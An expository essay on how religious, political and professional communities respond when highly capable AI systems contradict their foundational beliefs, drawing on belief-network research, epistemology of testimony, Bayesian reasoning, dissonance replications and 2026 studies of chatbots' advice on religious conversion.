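# How communities respond when superhuman AI systems contradict their foundational beliefs

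## What it means for an AI system to contradict a foundational belief

Religious, political and professional communities treat some beliefs as settled. They base rules, offices and further beliefs on them, and newcomers learn them early. Scholars have long studied what happens when evidence contradicts such beliefs. Sociologists have followed sects whose prophecies failed, and historians have traced how churches dealt with astronomy and evolution. AI systems are a new source of contrary claims. In some subjects they now outperform the best human experts, which makes their answers hard to dismiss, but most people who read those answers cannot check them.

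When an AI system contradicts a community's foundational belief, the community may reject the answer, reinterpret the belief, openly accept the correction or move to a more extreme position, and some members may leave. The outcome probably depends partly on the belief and partly on whether anyone can test the AI system's claim.

### Foundational and peripheral beliefs

A foundational belief is one that a community treats as part of its identity and from which it derives other beliefs, rules or authority. A peripheral belief is one that members could give up while leaving nearly everything else in place. Most Christians hold that Jesus rose from the dead, and churches base the celebration of Easter, the hope of their own resurrection and much of the apostles' authority on that belief. The number of wise men who visited the infant Jesus is peripheral. Marxist-Leninist parties hold that history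 moves through class struggle toward communism and that the party understands this movement. They base their claim to rule alone on this belief, and missing a steel production target does not undermine it. Fingerprint examiners hold that no two fingers leave the same print, and an identification in court owes much of its weight to that belief, while their views on which powder lifts a print best are peripheral.

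The social psychologist Milton Rokeach, in *Attitudes, Values, and Beliefs*, divided beliefs more finely. At the core he put things that everyone takes for granted ("this is a table") and convictions from personal experience that don't depend on anyone else's agreement. Next came beliefs about which authorities to trust, then beliefs that people take from those authorities, and last, matters of taste. On this scheme, a believer's view of divorce is fairly easy to change if the right authority announces the change, but trust in the authority itself is harder to change. A foundational belief is usually either a belief about which authority to trust or a belief that supports that trust, so a member who gives it up on an AI system's word has also shifted trust from the old authority to the AI system.

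A newer approach measures the position of a belief instead of sorting beliefs into kinds. Brandt, Sibley and Osborne (2019), in *What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?*, treated each political attitude in seven waves of a New Zealand survey as a node in a network. They linked two nodes by the correlation that remained after controlling for all the others. They then computed three scores:

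- strength, the sum of the absolute weights of a node's links;
- closeness, one divided by the summed distances from the node to all other nodes;
- betweenness, the number of shortest paths between other nodes that run through it.

Attachments to parties and to labels such as "liberal" were much more central than policy positions (by 0.78 to 0.97 standard deviations). A political community's foundational belief may therefore be closer to "we are the party of working people" than to any policy, so an AI system's finding that a favorite policy fails may do less damage than an outsider expects.

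A foundational belief should be defined by what depends on it, because whether such beliefs are especially hard to change is an open question. Rokeach thought they were the hardest to change, and reported that under hypnotic suggestion core beliefs changed least and matters of taste most. *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes* (Brandt and Vallabha, 2023) tested the idea in three experiments with nearly 3,500 American conservatives and liberals. Messages that recast a position in terms of the audience's own moral values persuaded people in 9 of 12 attempts, and central attitudes were no harder to change than peripheral ones. The experiments dealt with individuals' political attitudes, so they do not establish whether the same is true of creeds that a community teaches and enforces, such as those of a church.

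### What an AI system might contradict, and how anyone could check

Foundational beliefs make very different sorts of claim, and the means of checking them differ accordingly.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could count as checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | Christ will return before a stated day | Waiting for the day and looking |
| Historical or physical claim | A whole people left Egypt together; no two fingers leave the same print | Excavation, documents, measurement, large databases |
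| Origin of a text | One prophet wrote the entire book | Comparing manuscripts, style and possible sources; dating ink and paper |
| Metaphysical claim | God exists; the soul survives death | Testing arguments for consistency; no observation that all sides would accept as decisive |
| Moral claim | Abortion is wrong; private property is unjust | Checking the factual premises and the consistency of the principles |
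| Human uniqueness | Only humans can reason or create; only humans have souls | For abilities, testing machines and animals; for souls or inner experience, no agreed test |

Many beliefs combine more than one kind of claim. The resurrection of Jesus is both a historical claim about a tomb and a metaphysical claim about God, and evidence about the first bears only indirectly on the second. Communities also change a belief from one kind of claim to another. After a prophecy fails, some groups teach that the event happened invisibly, which turns a dated prediction into a metaphysical claim.

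The fingerprint example shows that people can misjudge whether an AI system has contradicted a belief even when the belief is a physical claim. Communications of the ACM's *Automating Detective Work* describes how Gabriel Guo and colleagues trained paired neural networks on fewer than 60,000 prints from a US government database. The networks could tell whether prints from two different fingers came from the same person with 85% accuracy, which is too low for a court but perhaps enough for a lead. According to Columbia Engineering, a forensics journal rejected the paper because "It is well known that every fingerprint is unique." This was a poor reason, since two prints can be similar without being identical, and so the result did not contradict the belief. Other experts objected instead that some similarity between one person's fingerprints was already known. One of them, the criminologist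 Simon Cole, added that nobody has ever proved that fingerprints are unique. Searching a database could not prove it either, although it could turn up a counterexample.

Moral claims raise a different difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides philosophers into optimists, who think people can take moral beliefs on another's word much as they take factual ones, and pessimists, who think something is wrong with doing so. Even if an AI system had an excellent record on every factual question related to abortion, a believer who sides with the pessimists would have a principled reason not to take its word on the moral question, though the same reason would apply to the word of a bishop or a party leader.

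People disagree about how far down the table AI systems can reach. In a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman expected them to give solid answers in history, social science and even philosophy, where people now rely on judgment. He argued that if people of every party and religion separately train systems to predict the world accurately, and then find ways to read off what those systems treat as true, the answers should match, much as geologists of all faiths agree about the age of the dinosaurs. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that philosophy offers no obvious feedback to train on. Shulman replied that questions with known answers can indirectly constrain the answers to questions without them. This is plausible for slanted history, where a reader can see it producing false beliefs about recorded facts. It is much harder to say which questions with known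 answers would constrain an answer about the existence of God.

Claims about human uniqueness are unusual because an AI system's output can be part of the evidence. A system that proves a theorem refutes the belief that only humans can prove theorems, whether or not people trust what it says, but outputting "I'm enjoying this conversation" does not by itself refute the belief that only humans can enjoy conversations. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people treat an AI system's date for the Battle of Hastings as testimony, to trust or verify as they would a person's, but dismiss all its reports of inner states because they believe it has no such states.

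### An event and a statement

Disconfirmation occurs when people observe something that conflicts with a belief, such as the predicted date of the end of the world passing uneventfully. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, writes that once the moment passes, "little doubt remains to either believer or nonbeliever" about whether the event occurred. Testimony is a claim that the hearer accepts or rejects on the word of the source, without checking it. When an AI system contradicts a believer about who wrote a holy book, its answer is testimony, because the believer has observed nothing new about the book itself.

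Some philosophers would hesitate to call those sentences testimony. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* points out that the usual definitions require a speaker who intends to communicate, and that present AI systems probably lack that intention. The definition above depends only on what the hearer does with the claim, so it covers claims made by a machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out two main views of when a hearer is justified in believing what a source tells them. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the source reliable, and those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists allow the hearer to believe the source unless they have a reason to think the claim false or the source unreliable. A member of a religious community can resist an AI system under either rule. Under the reductionist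 rule, they can resist because few members have tested the system themselves, and most of what they know about its record comes from journalists and companies, which is also testimony. Under the non-reductionist rule, anyone who already holds a foundational belief will think they have a reason to consider the contrary claim false, though whether it is a good reason depends on what supports the belief.

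Doubt of this kind need not be stubbornness. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should generally defer to an AI system of demonstrated superiority, but lists four grounds for holding back:

- the question lies outside the domain in which anyone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring error;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
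- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account.

A theologian could raise all four objections in good faith against a claim about God. The first would often fail against a claim about a manuscript's date, and the other three would need specific details.

People may not doubt the system, however. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reviews studies in which users deferred to AI systems to their serious detriment, including one in which users in India often took AI judgments to be correct whatever the stakes. People can also sometimes check a system's testimony for themselves. If the system's answer names a document and a skeptic finds it in the archive, the skeptic no longer depends on the system. Guo's team took a similar step when a reviewer would not believe the networks. They found that the networks relied on the ridge patterns near the center of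 the finger, which gave examiners something to look at.

Research on failed prophecy applies only partly to AI. Believers can hardly deny that a predicted date has passed, so they have to explain the failure, but they can simply doubt an AI system's statement. Plain rejection is therefore likely to be more common with AI, at least until members can see the evidence for themselves. The failed predictions were also seldom foundational. Melton calls a prediction "only one support device for the group, not the essential rafter", while an AI system's answer might contradict a foundational belief. The most famous case is also in doubt, since Kelly (2025) reports that the group soon abandoned its prophecy and dissolved.

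### What AI systems can do in late 2026

An AI system is superhuman in a subject if it outperforms the best human experts in that subject, so a system can be superhuman in one subject and not in another. The subjects in which AI is superhuman are changing quickly. Lange, relying on data from 2024, still listed competition-level mathematics among the weaknesses of AI. By September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners accepted, in Terence Tao and colleagues' *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that AI can solve major open problems. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry found that Google DeepMind's model had predicted that season's hurricane tracks better than the official US forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. AI did less well at everyday professional work in Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November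 2026). Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any of them. The models struggled to pick out the key findings. People can score answers about mathematics and hurricanes, but they have no way of scoring answers about God, the soul or the good that all sides accept. Nobody can therefore show that a system is superhuman on those questions, even if its answers look learned.

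### One congregation, five outcomes

The Lamp Chapel is an invented congregation of three hundred people. Its foundational belief is that its founder, Ruth Amsel, wrote the Book of the Lamp in a single night in 1871 as an angel dictated it. The book is the basis for the chapel's marriage rules and for the right of Amsel's successors to lead. One member gives a scan of the book to an AI system that traces the sources of texts better than the best human scholars. According to the system, a third of the book is lightly reworded from a printer's pamphlets of the 1840s.

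Rejection means keeping the belief unchanged and denying the AI system's claim or the standing of its source. For example, a congregation's elders might decide that nothing has changed, and tell members that unbelievers built the machine and that no machine can detect an angel.

The young pastor is less comfortable with that. In a series of sermons, the pastor explains that "dictation" never meant word-by-word speech, and that the angel guided Amsel's hand to what was true in the books around her. This is reinterpretation, which keeps the words of a belief but changes what people take them to mean. Members still recite the unchanged creed every week.

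Four members drive to the county archive, find the pamphlets and compare them with the book. They persuade the chapel's school to print a new lesson, which teaches that Amsel compiled the book from earlier writings and that the chapel used to teach otherwise. This is accommodation, in which a community accepts the claim, openly changes its belief or practice, and continues. The lesson and the sermons may leave people believing much the same thing about Amsel, but only the lesson states that the teaching has changed.

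A dozen others conclude that the chapel is under attack. They move to a farm and make their families hand over their phones, and one member of the group threatens the archivist. Radicalization is a move to more extreme commitment, including support for coercion or violence. It can accompany rejection, as it does here. The people on the farm and the elders believe the same thing about the book but differ in what they are willing to do for it.

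Over the following year, thirty people stop coming. This is disaffiliation, which means leaving a community or ceasing to identify with it. Counting the departures would not show why people left, because their reasons differ. Some leave because the pamphlets convinced them, a few because the new school lesson looks to them like surrender, and two teenagers had already been losing interest.

All of this happened in one chapel, in response to one answer. The statement "the Lamp Chapel rejected the claim" would be accurate only for the elders and perhaps a majority of the members.

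The definitions also don't require the system to be right. Suppose a historian later shows that the printer put false dates on pamphlets from the 1880s and had copied from Amsel. The elders would then have been correct, though not for the reasons they gave, and the school would have rewritten its lesson because of an error. The same system could also have supported the chapel, for instance by matching the manuscript's handwriting to Amsel's letters and so countering a local rumor that a nephew wrote it. Elders who welcomed that result after dismissing the pamphlet result would owe the congregation an explanation of why the system is reliable about handwriting but not about sources.

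## How people weigh a source that contradicts a core belief

The elders of the invented Lamp Chapel protected their belief about the book by deciding that the machine cannot detect an angel. People can nearly always protect a belief this way, because testing a doctrine always involves other assumptions. The AI system's answer depends on the scan, the system's training and the dates on the pamphlets, and a member can blame any of them for the contradiction. Whether the blame is reasonable depends mostly on how much the member trusted each one beforehand.

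### Auxiliary hypotheses

An auxiliary hypothesis is a supporting assumption that people can change to save a core belief from contrary evidence. The physicist Pierre Duhem observed that an experiment never tests one hypothesis by itself. When a measurement contradicts a prediction, the physicist learns that there is a mistake somewhere in the theory, the instruments or the calculations, but not where. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to every belief, including those of mathematics and logic. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used it to explain why scientists sometimes keep a theory for centuries despite contrary results. In Lakatos's account, they protect a "hard core" of a few claims by changing the "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around it.

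Changing an auxiliary hypothesis can lead to a discovery or a dead end. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) gives an example of each from astronomy. Uranus did not follow the path that Newton's theory predicted, and in 1845 Le Verrier and Adams attributed this to an unseen planet. Observers found that planet, Neptune, a year later. Le Verrier also attributed an oddity in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it does not exist, and Einstein's theory explained the oddity.

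Lakatos judged a series of theories by whether the changes from one theory to the next led to new predictions, some of which came true. A believer who blames the AI system can meet the same standard. If the system is biased against scripture, it should also report borrowed passages in religious texts known to be original, and someone could test it on a few such texts. Gershman describes a similar check from the 1920s, when two laboratories disagreed about whether certain radioactive experiments gave off particles. Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen, but Ernest Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when the apparatus could not have been emitting particles.

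A source's claims are harder to check when nobody else has an instrument as good. Galileo's critics could reasonably question his reports of mountains on the moon, because the telescope was unfamiliar and many others available in 1610 were too poor to show the same details. Someone judging a superhuman system's claims is in a similar position, though they can still check many historical claims against archival records.

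### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a believer should blame the source for a contradiction. Suppose a believer gives a doctrine a 95% chance of being true and the AI system a 70% chance of being reliable on this subject. A reliable system is right 98% of the time, while an unreliable one is biased and always outputs "false". The believer treats the doctrine's truth and the system's reliability as independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of each combination. The system then outputs "false" for the doctrine.

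| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of the output "false" | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine true, AI reliable | 66.5% | 2% | 1.33% | 3.8% |
| Doctrine true, AI biased | 28.5% | 100% | 28.50% | 82.0% |
| Doctrine false, AI reliable | 3.5% | 98% | 3.43% | 9.9% |
| Doctrine false, AI biased | 1.5% | 100% | 1.50% | 4.3% |

The products add up to 34.76%, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. Belief in the doctrine is now about 86%, the sum of the two rows in which the doctrine is true, and trust in the AI system is about 14%, the sum of the two rows in which the system is reliable. Belief has fallen by 9 points and trust by 56, though the believer has made no mistake in reasoning. Trust fell further because, before the answer came, the believer thought a biased system six times as likely as a false doctrine (30% against 5%), which made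 bias the more likely explanation for the answer.

An unbeliever who starts with the same 70% trust but gives the doctrine only a 5% chance of being true has little reason to suspect the system, so their trust slips to about 69%. Two people who trusted the AI system equally can therefore disagree sharply about it after one answer, even if both reason in good faith.

Higher initial trust changes the result substantially. If the believer starts out 99% sure that the system is reliable, belief in the doctrine falls to about 37%, while trust falls only to 87%. Most of the remaining belief rests on the chance that a reliable system has made an honest error. Initial trust has to reach about 97% before the answer lowers this believer's belief in the doctrine to 50%. Few people would trust a system that much on a religious subject, however good it is at mathematics or forecasting hurricanes.

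Gershman, following the philosopher Michael Strevens, gives a simpler formula for a source that never errs when it is reliable:

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Here h is the core belief, a is the auxiliary hypothesis that the source is reliable, and d is the contrary evidence. With 95% confidence in h and 70% in a, the formula gives 85%, close to the result above. Both the formula and the example assume that an unreliable source was certain to give the contrary answer. Gershman reviews evidence that people, including young children, prefer explanations that make a surprising event certain over those that leave it to chance. But a milder suspicion protects the belief less. If a biased system would output "false" only half the time, the believer's confidence falls from 95% to 79% instead of 86%.

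A believer's loss of trust in a source also protects their other doctrines. If the system then contradicts a second, unrelated doctrine that the believer also holds at 95%, belief in it falls only to about 94%, because trust now starts at 14%. This helps explain why people attack a source as a whole instead of disputing its reports one at a time. Gershman's examples include the campaigns by the tobacco industry against research on smoking and by creationists against evolutionary biology.

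Bayes' rule does not justify every loss of trust in a system. If the system had answered "true", the believer's confidence in the doctrine would have risen to 99.9%, and they would have had to conclude that the system was reliable, since a biased one never gives that answer. The believer's confidence after each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer, averages to the 95% they started with. Someone who knows in advance that they will be at least as confident in the doctrine after either answer, and more confident after a favorable one, is violating the rule. A congregation could guard against this by writing down how much it trusts a system before anyone asks the question.

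### Why a second AI system adds little

Suppose the believer consults a second AI system, trained on much the same text by much the same methods, and it also outputs "false". If any bias comes from the shared training, either both systems have it or neither does, so the second answer lowers belief only from 85.8% to 85.4%. The agreement makes a chance error by a reliable system less likely, but the believer mainly suspects bias, and two systems with the same bias would agree anyway. If the systems' reliability were independent, a second "false" would lower belief to 66%, and a third would lower it to 38%.

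The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that if a guru's followers repeat whatever the guru says, true or false, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. This applies to believers as well as machines. A thousand members of the Lamp Chapel who all learned about the angel from Ruth Amsel are hardly better evidence than Amsel alone. Carl Shulman has proposed that people of every party and religion train their own AI systems. Agreement among those systems would be stronger evidence, but only if their biases differed. Systems that different groups adjusted from the same base model might still share its bias.

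### When to defer

The calculation requires a number for how much to trust the source, and philosophers disagree about how an ordinary person should arrive at one. Goldman suggested that a layperson choosing between rival experts consider how well each one argues, how many other experts agree, and each one's credentials, possible biasing interests and track record. He thought the track record might be the best guide, because people can sometimes check an expert's predictions, such as the time of an eclipse, without understanding the method.

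Some of this advice works poorly when the source is an AI system. A fluent argument is weak evidence if the system can argue fluently for almost anything, and several systems may agree only because their training overlaps. A system's track record is still useful for judging its claims about manuscripts, but not its claims about God.

Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), asks whether a person may count an adviser's disagreement as evidence against the adviser. Two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a close finish and name different winners. Elga argues that neither may conclude "I saw my horse win, so my friend must have made the mistake." Each should be as confident in their own answer as they would have been, before the race, that they would be right if the two disagreed. Here that is 50%. The believer in the worked example seems to break this rule by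 using their own 95% confidence to judge the system less reliable.

Elga gives people more room to keep their own view in disputes like the one over abortion. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related questions, so each has long thought the other unreliable on the whole subject. If they set those questions aside, they have no neutral way to judge each other's reliability. A dispute about whether God exists looks much more like this than like a disagreement over a horse race, though a dispute about whether a third of a book copies a printer's pamphlets is closer to the race.

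Linda Zagzebski argues for a stronger kind of deference in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). If someone conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working the matter out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons rather than be added to them. On this view, a believer who accepted the AI system as an authority on the subject would have nothing left to weigh. But Zagzebski uses the same reasoning to defend trust in a religious community, so a member may have two authorities that contradict each other and would have to decide by their own reflection which one to follow. Jennifer Lackey has objected that people who let an authority replace all their own reasons have no basis for noticing when it tells them something monstrous. This objection is especially strong for AI systems because they can be badly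 wrong on one question even after answering another brilliantly.

Alvin Plantinga argues in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000) that if God exists and designed people to sense this, belief in God can be knowledge without outside evidence or argument, much as memory can. One of his examples is a person who clearly remembers walking alone in the woods when a letter was stolen, although all the evidence points to them as the thief. That person can reasonably keep believing they are innocent, even though nobody else should believe it.

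Critics reply that any community could defend any belief this way. Plantinga accepts that whether Christian belief has this standing depends largely on whether it is true, so an outsider who doubts the belief has no reason to grant it that standing. He also accepts that contrary evidence can sometimes defeat such a belief. His argument is much more plausible for a sense of God's presence than for a book's composition date, which few people would claim to perceive directly.

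Pessimists about moral testimony think people should not simply defer to others on moral questions. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that a person should aim to understand why an act is wrong, and that taking someone's word for it does not provide this understanding. Other philosophers point out that nobody can identify moral experts without first taking a side on moral questions, so even someone willing to defer would find it hard to decide how much to trust a source. Neither point gives a community member a reason to ignore a moral argument they can follow step by step.

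### Can contrary evidence strengthen a belief?

In the worked example, belief can fall a lot or a little, but it cannot rise, because neither kind of AI system is more likely to output "false" when the doctrine is true than when it is false. Some experiments seem to show belief rising in real people. In 1975 the psychologist C. Daniel Batson had young people read a story in which church leaders covered up new evidence against the idea that Jesus is the son of God. *Rational processing or rationalization?* (2012), a blog post that quotes Batson's paper at length, describes the participants as 50 girls in the youth program of a Presbyterian church in New Jersey. The less religious girls became less certain of their beliefs, and the more religious girls became more certain.

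Batson took this to be rationalization. But in the quoted conclusion he also says that the evidence has no effect on believers who refuse to accept the facts, while it may make those who accept them more fervent. The study divided 50 girls by belief and then by whether they accepted the story, which left very small groups, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that the more religious girls in Batson's study might have been reasoning correctly. Two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence if they disagree about something else that affects what it means. For example, two spectators who agree that white is winning a chess game may disagree about which player is stronger because they disagree about who is playing white. In Batson's study, the girls could have differed in worldview.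 Someone with a Christian worldview may expect that if Jesus is the son of God, people will keep attacking his followers' faith, and may therefore take an attack as evidence that he is. With probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose for illustration, confidence that Jesus is the son of God rises from 82% to 87% for a person who strongly favors this worldview and falls from 18% to 14% for one who strongly doubts it. A community whose scriptures warn of clever deceivers could likewise take a hostile answer from an AI system as evidence that its beliefs are true.

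Jern and colleagues offered this only as a possible explanation, since nobody had measured what the girls expected. They tested the general idea on 417 people recruited online. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two conflicting test results. For some, the chart gave good reason to dismiss one result as a fluke and become more certain of their first judgment. Others had reason to become less certain. The researchers reminded some participants that both tests could not be right. In that group, 43% of those who should have become more certain did so, compared with 22% in a control group. Of those who should have become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% in the control group.

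Without the reminder, people most often became less certain, even where they should have become more certain according to the model. What they already knew therefore affected their responses, but many did not follow the model. Gershman also leaves open whether people really reason this way, and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks they do not. In his view, belief change looks more like a psychological immune system than an approximation of Bayes' rule.

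*When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, revived interest in beliefs that grow stronger when challenged. They gave 130 undergraduates a mock news story about Iraq. Some students read a version with a correction reporting that US weapons inspectors had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. About a third of the conservatives who read the story without the correction believed that Iraq had possessed such weapons just before the invasion, compared with nearly two thirds of the conservatives who read the correction. This became known as the backfire effect, and journalists often described it as a general law, although Nyhan and Reifler's follow-up experiment did not find it among conservatives as a whole.

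Larger experiments have mostly failed to find a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it contradicts. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. Nyhan and Reifler then worked with them on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, in which Donald Trump's supporters read corrections of his campaign claims. They became more accurate about the facts but no less favorable to Trump. That fits the finding by Brandt and colleagues that attachments to parties are more central than policy positions. But these experiments mostly concerned facts that people could accept without leaving a group. Participants also answered in private, so the experiments did not test Batson's belief that declaring a belief publicly makes it harder to revise.

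### Cognitive dissonance in the laboratory

Batson was testing an idea from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, a year after co-writing a study of a failed prophecy. The theory holds that people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs or actions conflict, and that they try to reduce it. A believer who cannot deny the evidence might reduce the discomfort by recruiting others or by finding new reasons to believe. Most laboratory work, however, has looked at conflicts between what people believe and what they do.

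In the most popular experiment, students write an essay in favor of a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Researchers remind some students that they are free to refuse and tell the others to start. According to the theory, students who feel free cannot blame the researcher for what they wrote, so they feel more dissonance and shift their opinion further toward the essay's position. A 1983 version with 30 students reported a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations.

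Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated this experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). The main comparison of opinions after the essay included 3,822 of the 4,898 people they recruited. Students who were reminded of their freedom did feel freer, but they were no more favorable to the unpopular policy than students who simply received instructions (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Students who argued for the policy did end up slightly more favorable to it than students who wrote about something else, by 0.26 standard deviations.

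Supporters of the theory can cite that smaller effect because arguing against one's own view is a kind of inconsistency, and these students also reported feeling more conflicted. But among students who argued against their own view under free choice, those who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favorable to the policy, which is hard to explain if students changed their minds to relieve discomfort. Those who changed their minds may instead have persuaded themselves while thinking up arguments. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), a reply to commentators, adds that much of the older research used too few participants. A preprint, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, examines evidence from outside the laboratory, including military conscription and fraternity hazing.

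The replication removes much of the support that dissonance theory could give Batson, but it does not refute him, because none of the students in it learned that a cherished belief was false. A forecast that believers will grow more fervent when an AI system contradicts them should therefore rest on evidence about believers rather than treat dissonance theory as established.

### Moving a belief out of reach

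People can also respond to contrary evidence by deciding that their belief never depended on evidence. Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (2015) that making parts of a belief system untestable gives it a "defensive" advantage, because nobody can refute those parts, and an "offensive" one, because believers are free to hold them more strongly.

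Two of their experiments tested the defensive side. In one, religious students in Canada read about the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. Those who read that the discovery threatened religion gave more weight to reasons such as "living a moral life would be impossible without God", and relatively less to historical and archaeological evidence, though this was mainly true of the highly religious (Fradera, 2015, *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications*). In the other experiment, 174 American supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage read supposed scientific findings about it. People on both sides were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion when the findings went against them, and a matter of fact when they supported them (Campbell and Friesen, 2015, *Why People "Fly from Facts"*).

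Researchers told 103 Americans either that science could never test whether God exists or that it might do so one day. Highly religious participants reported stronger beliefs if they had read that God's existence was untestable. Patheos' *Why are unfalsifiable beliefs so attractive?* (2014) describes this as believers becoming more convinced, while Fradera describes it as believers wavering when they heard that a test was possible. Comparing the two groups cannot show which group's beliefs changed.

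The experiments on religion have another weakness, which the researchers acknowledged. A religion's central claims may be untestable, so a believer who falls back on them under pressure may be holding on to what matters most rather than evading the evidence. The experiment on same-sex marriage provides stronger evidence, because people's view of what kind of question it was depended on which side the findings favored. An AI system's answer could prompt the same change. A member who had always cited a prophet's authorship as proof of a book's authority might, after a contrary answer, say that its authority comes from the lives it has changed. That may be the better reason, but it would be more convincing if the member had given it before the AI system answered.

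Campbell and Friesen also found some sign that the process can work in reverse. They reminded about half of 179 Americans that much of President Obama's performance could be tested, then asked everyone to rate it in areas such as job creation. The reminder reduced the gap between supporters' and opponents' ratings by about 40%. A president's record on jobs is very different from a religious creed, and no congregation was watching the participants, so it is unclear whether agreeing on a test in advance would similarly help a religious community.

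## What AI systems say about contested beliefs, and how far they change minds

Chatbots seldom tell people outright that their religion is false, but their answers still favor some beliefs over others. Which beliefs they favor depends partly on the company that made the model. In experiments where an AI system argues against a belief, many people move toward its view, and some of that change lasts for weeks or months.

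### Advice about changing religion

In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 20 language models for advice about converting from one religious identity to another. They used 14 identities, including Latter-day Saint, atheist and agnostic, which gives 14 × 13 = 182 possible conversions, counting each direction separately. Most of the researchers work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

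For each conversion, the researchers sent every model the same short message, in which an imaginary user said they had belonged to one religion all their life, were "now feeling drawn toward becoming" a member of another, and wanted the model's thoughts. The models had no chat history and no instructions from a company or developer. A separate run of GPT 5.4 scored the 3,640 responses from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. Six people also scored 28 of the responses, and GPT 5.4's scores were within one point of theirs in 88% of comparisons.

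The researchers did not count encouragement or discouragement as a fault in itself. A model could reasonably urge caution on everyone, or support everyone's choice. They looked instead for differences between joining a religion and leaving it:

Asymmetry = (1/R) × Σ |J − L|

Here R is the number of religions, J is the average score when the user wants to join a given religion, and L is the average score when the user wants to leave it. The invented scores below show how the measure works for a model tested on only three religions.

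| Religion | Average for joining (J) | Average for leaving (L) | J − L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Buddhist | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Jehovah's Witness | 2.5 | 5.5 | −3.0 |

The asymmetry is the average size of the gaps, ignoring their direction. Here it is (1.0 + 0 + 3.0) / 3, or about 1.3. A model that treated joining and leaving alike for every religion would score zero.

None of the 20 models scored zero. All of them encouraged joining the Catholic Church more than leaving it, and encouraged leaving Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining. On average, the models also favored the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism and disfavored atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would support leaving were about twice as high for atheism as for Catholicism. These averages offer little evidence that chatbots steer people toward unbelief, although Grok 4.20, which had the strongest asymmetries,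 did favor atheism and agnosticism.

The averages also hide differences between models. Buddhism's average was almost neutral because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored it, while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and two Chinese models strongly disfavored it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions of every kind, while other companies' models tended to encourage them. Differences between models, including how each one treated particular religions, accounted for about 36% of the variation in scores. Israelsen and colleagues doubt that raw training text alone could produce so much variation, and suspect that the companies' later training plays a large part.

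A low score for joining a religion does not mean the model called the religion false. GPT 5.4 advised a Protestant to be very cautious about joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, but the reasons it gave included practical concerns such as pressure to conform and the shunning of former members. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to contradicting a belief when it warned a Jewish user that the group has a "well-documented history of failed prophecies". Some religions also do not seek converts, which could explain part of a gap between the scores for joining and leaving.

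The study has other limits. The imaginary user sent only one message. Rewording it shifted the scores without changing the overall pattern, but the researchers tried this with only three models and four religions. They also described the scoring task to GPT 5.4 as bias detection, which may have affected the scores it gave. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, and their answers could lean differently.

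### Surveys of models' worldviews

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) also gave eight models the sort of questionnaire that psychologists give people, with 42 multiple-choice questions about human nature, truth, morality and the universe. They asked each question ten times, shuffling the options and giving the model no memory of earlier answers. For 53 of the 119 possible answers, either every model chose the answer every time or no model ever chose it. For example, all eight described political and economic systems as unjust, and all placed the highest state of consciousness beyond the individual ego.

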